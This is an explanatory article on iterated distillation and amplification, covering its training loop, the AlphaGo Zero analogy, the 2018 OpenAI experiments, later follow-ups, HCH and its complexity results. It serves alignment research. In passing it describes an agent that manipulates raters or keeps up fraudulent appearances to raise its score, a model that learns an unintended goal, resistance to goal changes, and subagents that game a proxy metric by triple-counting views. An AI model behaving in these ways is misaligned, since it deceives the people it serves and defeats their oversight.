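# Iterated distillation and amplification: its variants and their claims to alignment

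## The problem and the basic scheme

Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), also called iterated amplification, is a scheme for training AI systems that exceed human ability but still try to do what their users intend, which is the goal of AI alignment. Paul Christiano developed it from 2016 on, at the University of California, Berkeley and then at OpenAI. The scheme repeats two steps. In the amplification step, a human works with many copies of the current model, and the group solves problems better, though more slowly, than the human or the model could alone. In the distillation step, a new model learns to match the group's performance at the speed of a single model. Copies of the new model then assist the human in the next round.

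### Safe training caps ability

Suppose someone wants to train an AI personal assistant and has a learning method that would make it far better at the job than any human if someone could write down exactly what the job is. Ajeya Cotra uses this example in a 2018 summary of IDA and places the available training methods on a spectrum from broad to narrow.

At the broad end, the assistant acts in the world, the client occasionally reports how satisfied they are with the results, and the assistant learns whatever behaviour raises the total score. This is reinforcement learning (training by reward) on outcomes. It can find strategies that no human would have thought of, but the score is only a proxy for what the client cares about. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user-reported satisfaction, which is easy to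 measure and usually goes along with real benefit. An agent that maximises it, however, may keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate people into giving high ratings. A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, a pattern economists call Goodhart's law.

At the narrow end, the assistant copies a human expert, or a human immediately scores each action for how reasonable it looks. This is much less risky because the assistant stays within the range of known human behaviour, but that also limits its ability. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, shows this limit by comparing a neural network trained to predict human experts' moves with one of the same design trained purely by self-play. The imitator remained better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training.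 Optimising hard for the outcome created no alignment problem in Go because the rules define the objective, but no such rules exist for a personal assistant.

If the human judges plans instead of demonstrating them, human ability limits the AI less, but still limits it. Steven Byrnes, in *Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics* (2026), imagines an AI that is inventing futuristic nanotechnology and considers a plan in terms its supervisor has never heard of. A learned copy of the supervisor's judgment would be no use in evaluating that plan. IDA is meant to solve this problem by keeping the narrow kind of training while raising the supervisor's ability, though Byrnes thinks it fails.

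### The loop

Cotra's summary writes the scheme as a short program, which comes down to this:

```
A ← an untrained model
repeat:
    A ← Distill(Amplify(H, A))
```

H is a human and A is the model. Amplify(H, A) is the human working with many calls to the model and aids such as external memory. Distill trains a fast new model on answers or judgments supplied by an overseer. On the first pass A is useless, so the overseer is effectively H alone and the first distillation is ordinary learning from a human.

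In the assistant example, H first trains a model, A[0], by imitation. Cotra assumes that A[0] is close to human level, which would require stronger imitation learning than existed in 2018. A[0] has no skills that H lacks, but it runs faster, and H can run as many copies as he or she likes. H has one copy find a time for the client's recurring team meetings, a second order lunch and a third balance the client's budget, then uses the results to make a decision. Each result is about as good as H would have produced with more time, and the combined decision is better than the one H would have made alone. A new model, A[1], learns to produce such decisions directly.

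In the second round, H works with copies of A[1]. Each copy does roughly what a human with a staff of assistants did in the previous round, so H can hand over larger tasks whole and focus on combining the results. A[2] learns from H and the copies working together.

Each repetition increases the number of humans a model can stand in for. If H consults k copies per question and every distillation is perfect, A[0] stands in for one human, A[1] for 1 + k, and A[n] for 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ. With ten copies per question, A[3] does the work of 1,111 humans using the compute of a single model. Real distillation is imperfect, so these figures are upper bounds. Christiano and colleagues describe the end product as approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. The idealised version is an unbounded tree of humans called HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". They also point out that the teamwork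 need not be efficient, because the next model can still learn from ten copies that together do only slightly better than one.

### The AlphaGo Zero analogy

The best-known working system similar to this loop is DeepMind's Go program, which Silver and Hassabis (2017) announced in *AlphaGo Zero* on 18 October of that year. The next day Christiano posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, which presents the program as a proof of concept for his own strategy.

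AlphaGo Zero has one neural network, which looks at the board and returns a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The program does not play the network's favourite move straight away. It first runs 1,600 simulated continuations, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search, with the network deciding which lines deserve attention. The search ends in a new set of move probabilities, π, usually much stronger than p. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

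(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the actual winner of the game. The second term pulls the network's first impressions towards the conclusions of the search. In Christiano's terms the search amplifies the network and the training distils the search. A better network makes for a better search, so the network is always chasing a target that moves ahead of it.

The ratings reported by Silver and colleagues suggest how much search and the network each contribute. After 40 days of training, the full program was rated 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network without search was rated 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of the search-based program that beat the European champion in 2015, so distillation had captured much of the benefit of search in a single pass through the network. But the network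 was still more than 2,000 points below the full program, a gap that matters for arguments that assume the distilled model is about as good as its overseer.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had arrived at the same loop for the board game Hex and called it expert iteration. The slow search is the "expert" and the fast network is its "apprentice". A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the plain search. The guidance halved the search's speed, but a plain search given twice as many simulations won only 56% of its games against the original. They also argue that the pace of learning depends on how far the improved expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the next apprentice recovers. Both quantities carry over directly to IDA.

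IDA has no counterpart to AlphaGo Zero's game score. The rules of Go determine a winner for every game, and AlphaGo Zero trains its network on that result, z. In IDA, the only standard for a good answer lies in how the human splits up questions and combines the replies, which usually involves value judgments as well as facts. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) describes expert iteration as strengthening an existing training signal, and iterated amplification as building one from scratch. In the comments under Christiano's post, one reader observed that somebody wins a simulated game even if both sides move at random, and that IDA gets no comparable signal. Another conceded that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded and more likely to be stable.

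The analogy also doesn't address alignment. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, notes that people measure a Go program on a single axis, without distinguishing its capability from its alignment. Christiano acknowledges in his post that tree search in pursuit of a simple real-world goal would not preserve alignment. He hopes that a different kind of amplification, closer to letting a well-meaning agent think for longer, would.

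### From ALBA to Cotra's three conditions

The idea is older than AlphaGo Zero. In 2016 Christiano proposed ALBA, in which a human trains a limited agent by reward, and an amplified version of that agent then trains a more capable one. Cotra's 2018 summary named the scheme IDA, and in October of that year Christiano and colleagues published a test of a version of it on toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the human. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities in AI reliability and security, still includes IDA among its research directions.

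Distill and Amplify are empty slots in all this. Cotra is explicit that they call for techniques nobody yet has, and lists three conditions that whatever fills them would seem to need, while doubting that these are enough:

1. Distillation preserves alignment. Given an aligned overseer, training yields a much faster model that behaves as the overseer would have, with no misaligned optimisation added and nothing important in the overseer's values lost.
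2. Amplification preserves alignment. Given an aligned model, there is a way of calling it many times that reliably avoids introducing misaligned optimisation.
3. Some humans can amplify without limit. Above some threshold of general competence, a person with enough time, memory and similarly able assistants can eventually solve any problem that an arbitrarily intelligent system could, and at least some human experts are above it.

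The first two conditions support an argument by induction. The base case is the human, who is aligned with their own values. A[0] learns from the human, so it is aligned too. The human working with copies of A[0] is therefore aligned, so A[1] is as well, and so on for every later model. The last condition is that capability keeps rising. If all three hold, the loop ends in a system that is far more capable than any human and still aligned with the human's values. Later sections cover objections to the inductive step. The slots were still open in 2023, when the survey *AI Alignment* described alignment-preserving forms of IDA for current models as a direction for future research.

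### Outer and inner alignment, corrigibility, competitiveness

IDA can fail to preserve alignment through a failure of either outer or inner alignment. Outer alignment means that a model that did perfectly on the training objective would do what we want. Inner alignment means that the model produced by training pursues that objective and not some other goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the distinction for learned models that themselves search for ways to reach a goal. In one of its examples, designers reward an agent for reaching the door in a maze, and all the doors in training are red. The agent may have learned to go to doors or to go to red things, and its training record would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to go to doors would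 still reach the door, while one that had learned to go to red things would go to the furniture. In IDA, outer alignment depends on whether the amplified overseer is a good thing to match, and inner alignment depends on whether Distill returns a model that is really trying to match it.

Corrigibility is a disposition to keep the overseer informed and in control and to accept correction. Christiano uses the word broadly, for an agent that helps people find out whether they built the right AI, fix it if they did not, and stay in charge of their resources. Corrigibility is close to alignment but not the same. Someone might want an agent that acts on its own best guesses and cannot be called back, for instance to make its behaviour predictable to others, and an aligned agent would then comply. By 2017 Christiano thought that corrigibility was the property the induction should preserve from round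 to round. Others define it more narrowly. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) gives a formal definition centred on whether an agent has reason to resist changes to its goal. To remove that reason, it proposes having the agent predict the reward it would get if it could block an update without penalty, and basing its reward on that prediction when it accepts the update.

An alignment method is competitive if it needs few more resources, and performs little worse, than less safe ways of training. Christiano (2017), in *Scalable AI control*, aims to find, for whatever kind of AI turns out to work, an aligned counterpart that is nearly as efficient, because developers would otherwise have an incentive to skimp on alignment. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, separates whether a team with a reasonable lead could train the system without losing that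 lead from whether the finished system can do the jobs people want advanced AI for. IDA should need few extra resources to run, since its product is just another trained model, but the resources needed for training are much less certain. One commenter under Christiano's AlphaGo Zero post considered a version of IDA that used only safe supervised learning in the distillation step. The commenter gave a 5% chance that it would reach general intelligence in at most twice the time an unrestricted project would need, and a 60% chance that it would take at most a hundred times as long. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much people disagreed, since Christiano was aiming for a ratio near one.

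### Where the variants differ

Nearly every later version of IDA keeps the loop but changes its parts. One choice is how to amplify the overseer. In the 2018 paper, the human asks the model a series of subquestions and then composes an answer. The model could instead work on one problem for longer, or help the human evaluate work that the human could not judge alone.

Another design choice is how the model learns from the amplified overseer. It can be trained to copy the overseer's answers or to produce answers that the overseer rates highly. The second option brings back the optimisation against a judge that narrow training was supposed to avoid, though the judge is now much stronger than a lone human.

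Variants also differ in who the overseer is. The 2018 paper already trains a second model to predict the human's decisions and uses it to generate most of the training data. Hubinger notes that this model can take the human's place some fixed fraction of the time. Some later systems replace the human in the overseer entirely.

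## The 2018 training algorithm and its experiments

In 2018, Christiano and colleagues implemented the Amplify and Distill steps for models that answer questions. The other variants are still easiest to describe by comparison with theirs.

The model, called X (Cotra's A), reads a large set of facts, called the context, and answers questions about it. The human, H, never sees the whole context. H asks subquestions one at a time and reads each reply before choosing the next. X answers most subquestions, but a few "primitive" ones, such as looking up a single fact, always get a correct reply automatically. These lookups tie the answers to the facts early in training, when X's own replies are random.

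### Four processes in parallel

Training consists of four processes that run at the same time:

1. Sample a question Q, let H answer it with X's help, and save the whole transcript: Q, every subquestion and subanswer, and the final answer A.
2. Train a second model, H′, on these transcripts to predict which subquestions H would ask and which final answer H would give.
3. Sample many more questions and let H′ answer them with X's help, in H's place. Save only Q and A.
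4. Train X to produce A directly from Q.

Steps 1 and 2 are meant to save H's time. H′ only has to learn how to split a question and combine the replies, often by a short rule that is the same in every context, whereas X has to learn to produce the answer in one step for any context. H′ can therefore learn from thousands of examples and then generate the millions that X needs. Christiano and colleagues expect this gap to persist on realistic tasks, because splitting a problem with X's help is easier than solving it without that help. They also expect H′ to need far more data on those tasks, since predicting a person's decisions might require a good language model.

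H must keep supplying new transcripts after the first batch because the input to H′ includes X's subanswers, which start as noise and gradually improve.

X learns from answers without receiving the subquestions used to produce them. Each training answer involves only one level of splitting, and X may learn a quite different method, perhaps one that handles the problem as a whole. This helps efficiency, since solving the pieces of a problem separately can be wasteful. But it also means that the transcripts show where X's training answers came from, not how X computes its own.

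### A worked example: fifth powers from squares

One of the tasks in the paper is to apply a permutation repeatedly. A permutation σ sends each element of a set to a different element. Here is one on eight elements:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 3 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 5 |

The notation σ^k(x) means the result of applying σ to x k times. H splits such questions with two rules, one for even powers and one for odd:

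σ^(2k)(x) = σ^k(σ^k(x))

σ^(2k+1)(x) = σ(σ^k(σ^k(x)))

Suppose X already knows squares but has never answered a question about fifth powers, and the next question is "what is σ⁵(1)?" Since 5 = 2·2 + 1, the odd rule gives σ(σ²(σ²(1))), and H′, having learned the rule from H, proceeds as follows:

- It asks X for σ²(1). X answers 6.
- It asks X for σ²(6). X answers 8.
- It looks up σ(8), a primitive question, and gets 5.
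- It gives 5 as the final answer.

Following the table step by step confirms this: 1 → 3 → 6 → 2 → 8 → 5. The question and the answer 5 become a training example for X, although nobody outside the loop supplied a fifth power. After enough examples like this, across many permutations, X can give fifth powers in a single call, and H′ can use them to build tenth and eleventh powers.

Computing squares and cubes doesn't require X, because two or three lookups are enough. Each level after that reaches powers twice as high, first 4 to 7, then 8 to 15, 16 to 31 and 32 to 63.

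The loop cannot check a label against the truth. If X had answered 7 instead of 8 to the second subquestion, H′ would have looked up σ(7) and recorded 4, and training would have pushed X towards the wrong answer.

### The question distribution and the slow average

X can help with fifth powers only if it has practised squares, even if the user cares only about high powers. The training questions therefore have to include every subquestion H might ask, and the subquestions of those, often enough for X to learn them. If training drew powers evenly from 2 to 63, more than half the questions would be about powers of 32 and above, and only about 3% would be about the squares and cubes on which everything else depends. Christiano and colleagues instead chose the level first, giving each of the five levels a fifth of the questions.

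*Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to care about the intermediate levels. It studies a related problem, composing k permutations. For a broad class of learning methods with realistic computing budgets, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with k if the learner sees only the final answers. The growth is polynomial if a curriculum doubles the number of composed permutations at each stage.

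The designer knows every subquestion of a toy task in advance, but Christiano and colleagues note that on a real task the designer would start with questions of intrinsic interest and have to construct a wider distribution of questions around them.

The second precaution is meant to keep training stable. X helps generate the answers it later learns from, so its temporary errors can enter its own training data. In step 3, H′ therefore consults a copy of X whose weights are a running average over roughly the last 1,000 training batches, rather than the newest version. Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a network also learns from its own estimates, uses a slowly changing "target network" for the same purpose. Early runs suggested that averaging made training more stable without slowing it much.

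### Five tasks and their results

The experiments used five problems from computer science. A short program served as H, and the table lists how many times it was queried during training.

| Task | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does x end up after k applications of σ? | Apply half the power twice | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | What is the value of x, given a list of definitions such as x := f(y, z)? | Look up the definition of x, evaluate y and z, then look up f | 6,000 |
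| Union find | What label belongs to the group of connected points that contains x? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one, then ask for the label of that point's group | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | How many steps is it from x to y in a network of one-way links? | Find the first step, then ask for the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | What is the sum of f over all six-digit binary strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two results | 10,000 |

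In the shortest path task, splitting a question into subquestions only has to improve slightly on X's own answer. To find the first step from x to y, H asks X that same question. H then gets a second candidate, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbour of x, and keeps whichever gives the shorter path according to X's distance estimates. X's early guesses are close to random, but choosing between two is slightly better than taking one, and X can learn from that improvement.

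Each task started at size 8 and grew to size 64, increasing whenever X could predict at least 85% of the answers in its training data. This gradual growth is separate from amplification. Christiano and colleagues also needed it for the ordinary supervised learning they ran as a comparison, which used the correct answers as labels.

X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised model. The experiment met OpenAI's stated goal, which was to match supervised learning with less information rather than beat it. The supervised model needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas H answered at most 24,000 calls on any task. The method reduced only the need for outside expertise. X still trained for slightly more steps than the supervised model, on answers that H′ and earlier versions of X had produced.

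Generating those answers roughly doubled the computation per question. Each answer takes between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′, and X trains on it about ten times before discarding it, so producing an answer takes about as much computation as learning from it. A second machine generated the answers in parallel, which kept the elapsed time the same. X could also read each context once and reuse that work for every question about it, which made training about ten times faster.

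X always lagged behind the amplified system it was trained to imitate. Christiano and colleagues plotted this for permutation powering, one level at a time. The amplified system quickly became perfect at squares and cubes, where it doesn't need X. At every higher level it was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needs several correct subanswers at once. If X gets 95% of squares right and its errors are independent, only about 90% of the training answers for fourth and fifth powers will be right. X imitates those answers and does a little worse. It therefore can't become reliable at one level until it is reliable at the level below. X did become reliable at each level on these tasks, but the chain was only five levels long and every lookup was free of error.

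### What the experiment left untested

The experiment shows that the loop can converge without an external score, which was in doubt after AlphaGo Zero. It does not address most of the alignment question.

Because a program played H, the experiments are no evidence about whether people can split real tasks this way, or whether a model could learn their messier decisions. OpenAI said that it had not yet used a human but planned to. The tasks also had known solutions, which the experimenters pretended not to have. These solutions made it possible to grade X, but IDA is meant for problems where nobody can grade the answers. X also learned by copying answers, whereas Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications X would instead be trained to maximise a reward learned from the amplified overseer.

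The experiment measured accuracy, not alignment. Every question has one correct answer, and a program that halves exponents has no intentions for X to preserve. The test problems were the same sizes as those in training, so accuracy on them could not reveal a failure of inner alignment.

### The 2019 proposals

*Machine Learning Projects for Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (Evans, Saunders and Stuhlmüller, 2019) proposed three ways to extend the 2018 paper, which was then still the only one to have implemented IDA. The 2018 experiments trained a new model for each task, and each model broke problems into smaller problems of much the same kind. The 2019 projects would train one model on problems that break down in many different ways. Stuhlmüller was at Ought, a research organisation that was running IDA-like experiments with people in place of models.

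The first project was on school mathematics. To find the derivative of a function at x = 1, for instance, a model could simplify the function, differentiate it and substitute the number, each as a separate subquestion. An ordinary Transformer, the standard neural network design for language, had scored 76% on a set of such problems and 50% on versions with larger quantities than it had trained on. Evans and colleagues wanted to test whether a model could do better by splitting the problems at test time as well as in training. In the second project, models would learn from the internal steps of running computer programs. The third would let a model decide when its quick answer was good enough and when to use slow decomposition instead, which would limit the damage from imperfect distillation.

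They also explained how IDA could fail even if every task is broken down correctly. A small network cannot multiply large integers in a single pass, however good its training labels are. More generally, one call to any model usually cannot do the work of a tree of calls that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. They hoped that a good approximation would be enough, as it is in Go.

These were invitations to collaborate, and the three were not working on the projects themselves. Ought later worked on the splitting itself, and Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, had people find and repair the weak steps in language-model programs. *Announcing the Farlamp project* described a direct follow-up, with funding from Christiano, that would convert the 2018 code to reinforcement learning, make the overseer fail on purpose, and test whether amplification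 raised or lowered the failure rate.

### Later tests of the same loop

A model may be able to progress to harder problems without splitting them into subproblems. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) had small models answer slightly harder problems directly and then train on their own answers. When digits were written in reverse order, a model progressed from adding 16-digit numbers to adding 100-digit numbers with almost no errors. With ordinary digit order, performance collapsed after a few rounds unless the researchers discarded suspiciously short answers. Multiplication and mazes also needed filtering. Some of the apparent effect of amplification may therefore come from a model's own ability to generalise to slightly harder problems, but that ability is fragile on more difficult tasks.

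In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. Their model starts with correct labels for easy problems. In each round it answers the parts of harder problems, a fixed rule combines the answers into labels, and the model trains on those labels. In a maze task, a model that began with single rooms learned to find routes through up to 13 rooms. Models that labelled the whole problem directly made little or no progress on mazes or addition under the same schedule.

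Shin and colleagues also give a condition under which splitting produces better labels than direct answers. Let ε be the fraction of labels with at least one wrong part, and ξ the fraction that would be wrong even if every part were right. The fraction of wrong labels is at most ε + ξ, so splitting helps whenever this sum is smaller than the model's error rate on whole problems.

The experiments show what happens when either term is large. A model that initially solved 99.4% of single rooms later averaged 80.9% on mazes of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started at 79.9% ended at 19.4%. In the addition task, the rule adds blocks of digits separately and joins the results, which gives wrong answers when a carry crosses between blocks, such as 33105 instead of 3405 for 1160 + 2245. Removing such cases from training restored progress, and the model still learned to handle carries between blocks.

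Filtering did not fix a third failure. The task was to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, and the rule took the longer of the runs found in the two halves. Joining 01111 to 11200 makes a run of six 1s, but the rule reports four. Filtering out such cases leaves no examples where the longest run is longer than those in the halves, and accuracy fell almost to zero when the true run was three symbols longer than either half's. This is the most worrying of the three results for IDA, because neither a better model nor more rounds can produce labels that the splitting rule cannot.

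The same pattern appeared in language models. After training on composed labels, a model with two billion parameters wrote correct chains of two to six text-processing commands 88% of the time when all the commands had appeared in training chains, but only 46% of the time when none had, although it had trained on each command individually. On questions that require several facts in sequence, training on composed labels improved models of all three sizes tested, even though only 45% of the first-round labels were correct for the smallest model and 65% for the largest.

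Shin and colleagues supplied the splits and the combining rules in all these tasks, so their system has no counterpart to H′. They leave open how a model could find good splits on its own and check them.

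## The limit of the scheme, a tree of humans consulting each other

The 2018 test problems could be split no more than five levels deep, but IDA itself sets no maximum depth. Much of the argument about its safety therefore concerns what the loop would produce if it ran forever with perfect training. For imitative amplification, the variant in which the model copies the amplified overseer's answers, that limit is HCH, a tree of humans who answer questions by consulting further humans. Christiano introduced the name in January 2016 and offered HCH as his best precise definition of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems.

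### The fixed point of amplification

Hubinger writes the amplification step as Amp(M), where M is the current model. For any question Q,

Amp(M)(Q) = the answer H gives to Q when H can put subquestions to M.

Imitative amplification trains M to imitate Amp(M), over and over. If the first model copies H perfectly and every later round of training is perfect too, then

M[0] = H working alone

M[n+1] = Amp(M[n])

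M[1] answers as H would after consulting people who work alone. M[2] answers as H would after consulting people who can consult others who work alone. In general, if M[n] matches a tree of depth n, then M[n+1] matches one person consulting several such trees, which is a tree of depth n + 1.

If each person asks ten subquestions, a tree of depth six contains 1,111,111 people, but they never have to be assembled for training. In the sixth round, one person produces a training answer by making ten calls to M[5], each of which stands in for 111,111 people. Each training answer in the first round also took one person and ten calls, in that case to M[0], and these requirements stay the same however large the tree becomes.

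The process reaches a fixed point when amplifying the model no longer changes its answers, so that M = Amp(M). M then answers any question as H would after consulting M, which is the definition of HCH. Hubinger notes that training would reach this point only with infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite time. The answer to a single question can stop changing much earlier. For example, a fifth power in the permutation task needs only a shallow tree, so further rounds don't change the answer.

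The equation M = Amp(M) can have more than one solution. If H passes every question on unchanged, the equation reduces to M(Q) = M(Q), which any answer satisfies. In a more disturbing solution, M gives the same answer to every question, and that answer is so persuasive that everyone who reads it gives it too. The solution is unique if every chain of subquestions ends. H can ensure this by asking only subquestions that are smaller in some fixed sense, or by attaching a count of the remaining levels to each one. Without such a rule, an imperfect training run might settle on a bad solution.

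Christiano also defined a version that someone could build with a real prediction algorithm, P. This version gives P's prediction of what a human would say after consulting that same predictor. It will generally be a worse guess about what the ideal tree would say than P's best guess, because P's errors enter at every level. It can't be more capable than P, and Christiano's intuition was that it would probably be less capable.

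### Weak and strong HCH

The tree described so far is weak HCH. Each person receives a question, sends subquestions down the tree and returns an answer. People in different branches can't talk to each other, so in a large mathematical project they might prove the same lemma thousands of times. Messages must be short enough for one person to read and write. Whatever people learn while working on a question is lost unless they put it in their answer.

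Strong HCH loosens these rules by also letting people communicate directly and share an external memory, according to *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views. The only addition Hubinger's proofs about strong HCH need is that messages can contain pointers. A pointer is a reference to stored text of any length, which can contain pointers of its own. Zhu warns that most people use "HCH" for the weak version, while Christiano, by 2018, used it for the strong one.

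The difference matters most for work that depends on accumulated knowledge. Suppose H knows no calculus and someone asks the tree how to build a rocket. Zhu thinks weak HCH would struggle with this. In strong HCH, people could build up the necessary knowledge in the shared memory even if nobody understood all of it, much as ants maintain a colony. Zhu is unsure how this would work in detail, and people's guesses vary widely. In one online discussion, an optimist estimated that ten levels, with ten subquestions and a day of thought per person, would be roughly enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, if people could use pointers. That tree would contain more than a billion people. The person who had asked for the estimate doubted it, since nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day.

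### How much each overseer reads

Designs also differ in how much each person in the tree may read. In 2018 William Saunders distinguished high-bandwidth from low-bandwidth overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has fifteen minutes to a day to read an ordinary request and as much supporting material as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only inputs from a fixed, finite set, and this applies to the replies to subquestions as well as the original question. Low-bandwidth overseers can forward material without looking at it, so the tree as a whole can still work on long documents.

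The restriction is for security. Some input, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a blackmail threat, might turn a well-meaning person against the task, and that person could then pass the input on to others. If the set of possible inputs is small enough, the designers can hope to verify that none of them has this effect. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs allow phrases of two words and 10³⁰ allow phrases of about seven.

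Showing each person only a small input is a severe limit. If the set of inputs is finite, the designers could in principle record what the person does with each one and replace the person with a lookup table. Low-bandwidth HCH can therefore do a task only if a vast number of lookup tables could do it. People who read a whole sentence use knowledge they can't put into words, and they lose much of it when they see only fragments, so tasks such as translation would suffer. Saunders concluded that with low-bandwidth overseers, humans would first have to work out explicitly how to reason, and the AI would then learn from that reasoning.

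He also warned that anyone who credits IDA with the advantages of both versions at once may be overconfident. High-bandwidth IDA seems understandable and close to something researchers could build, but Christiano's optimism about scaling safely applied mainly to the low-bandwidth version. Hubinger, by contrast, thinks IDA needs high-bandwidth overseers and doubts that low-bandwidth ones can do very much.

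### Computational reach

Complexity theory classifies problems by the time or memory it takes to solve them, so it offers a way to measure how far the tree could exceed the people in it. Hubinger applied it to IDA and some rival schemes in two posts in 2020. The second, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, strengthened several results of the first. They use five classes of problem, each of which contains the ones before it:

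- P: a program can solve the problem in a time that grows only polynomially with the length of the question.
- PSPACE: a program can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXP: a program can solve it in exponential time.
- NEXP: whenever the answer is yes, there is a proof of this that a program can check in exponential time.
- R: some program eventually gives the right answer, with no limit on time or memory.

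Hubinger assumes an ideal human, H, who can carry out any polynomial-time procedure and consult the model along the way. The model can be arbitrarily powerful, and training finds one that performs perfectly on the objective. A scheme "accesses" a class if, for every problem in it, H has a strategy under which any perfectly trained model gives the right answers. The proven classes are lower bounds, so a scheme might also access problems outside its proven class.

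The comparison includes debate, in which two models argue in front of a human judge, and market making, in which one model predicts what the human will conclude and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction.

| Scheme | First post | Second post |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating an unaided human | P | P |
| Debate | PSPACE | PSPACE |
| Imitative amplification, weak HCH | PSPACE | EXP |
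| Approval-based amplification | PSPACE | EXP |
| Recursive reward modelling | PSPACE | EXP |
| Market making | EXP | EXP |
| Debate with cross-examination | NEXP | NEXP |
| Imitative amplification, strong HCH | R | R |
| Market making with pointers | R | R |

In the proofs for HCH, the people in the tree simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. In the PSPACE proof, each person receives a complete snapshot of the machine, carries out one step and asks another copy of H about the new snapshot. Eventually someone receives a snapshot of the machine about to finish, and the result is passed back up the chain. A machine with polynomial memory has snapshots short enough to send, no matter how many steps it takes.

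A machine that runs for exponential time can fill a tape too long for any message, so in the EXP proof nobody sends the whole tape. The person at the top calculates an upper limit on the machine's running time and asks what state the machine is in at that step. The next person answers by asking about the machine's state one step earlier and about the symbols at and beside the point where it was reading. Those questions lead to others about earlier steps, back to the start, where H knows the answer. Even very large step numbers are short to write down, with at most 31 digits for a machine that runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

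In strong HCH, people can store a Turing machine's tape and send each other pointers to the parts on either side of the current position. The length of the tape then no longer matters, so the tree can follow any computation that eventually stops and therefore reaches R, the class of decidable problems.

The result for weak HCH also holds for approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling because H can choose how to rate answers. If H gives the highest rating to the answer closest to the one H would have given in imitative amplification, the best-rated answers are the same in all three schemes. The schemes tie in the table because the proof uses this rating rule, so the tie is not evidence that they would behave alike if people rated answers in the ordinary way.

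Real people and models don't meet the assumptions. Nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, for example, although the task is in P. Hubinger describes the proofs as something like analogies that help to show how powerful each scheme is in theory. One reader argued that nobody can build the perfectly trained model, because nobody can build a machine that solves such hard problems at scale. On this view, the existing safety arguments don't establish the safety of any real system, because they are about the perfectly trained model. Hubinger agreed that IDA needs guarantees that hold even when training falls short of the optimum, but did not think this was necessarily bad news for the scheme.

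Researchers still use this approach. *Computational Complexity Theory*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, addresses when schemes for supervising stronger AI systems have good equilibria, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be.

### The argument that the tree is aligned

Hubinger argues that imitative amplification has a good claim to outer alignment because its limit consists entirely of humans. The designers choose these people and can tell them how to work, so all the optimisation in the tree should come from people who are trying to help. The argument does not apply to approval-based training, whose limit also contains models that search for highly rated answers. Hubinger counts the tree as aligned if it is trying to do what its users want, even if it makes honest mistakes.

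He adds the condition that the designers can instruct people not to do things like run arbitrary Turing machines. A person who mechanically carries out the steps of an unknown program may be helping it pursue a goal that nobody in the tree has. Hubinger's complexity proofs have H do this, so they don't show how much the tree could achieve under the safer instructions.

A critic pointed out that HCH is trivially aligned if the instructions are strict enough, for instance if people may only answer simple arithmetic questions, so the claim that it is aligned is meaningful only at a given level of ability. Hubinger accepted this and restated his view, saying that a tree of real people with careful instructions is more likely to be uncompetitive than unaligned.

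#### Optimisation that nobody intended

An argument that persuades each reader to repeat it can travel from the bottom of the tree to the top whether or not it is true. Hubinger mentions this kind of "memetic selection" as a source of optimisation that the designers would need to keep out. Another commenter observed that human society, which also contains only humans, often does things that no intelligent individual would choose.

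The problem can arise without a persuasive idea. Zhu imagines an operator who wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of assistants proposes increasing the number of views as a subgoal. Another group, which doesn't know what the subgoal is for, competently achieves it by counting every view three times. Each group has done its job, but the system as a whole is optimising for something nobody wants.

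Low-bandwidth oversight is one response to persuasive inputs, but it would not prevent the YouTube mistake and might make it more likely, because each person would know even less about the purpose of the work. More context would help the second group notice that triple-counting is pointless, but it would also leave more room for a harmful argument to persuade them. Zhu lists how to combine aligned agents without introducing misaligned behaviour as an open question in Christiano's programme.

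#### Short thoughts in place of long reflection

A person with fifteen minutes and an unfamiliar subquestion may behave quite differently from the same person after years of reflection. Each person in HCH thinks only briefly, although the tree's total thinking time is enormous. Some critics see no reason to expect the tree to reach the same conclusions as one long-lived thinker.

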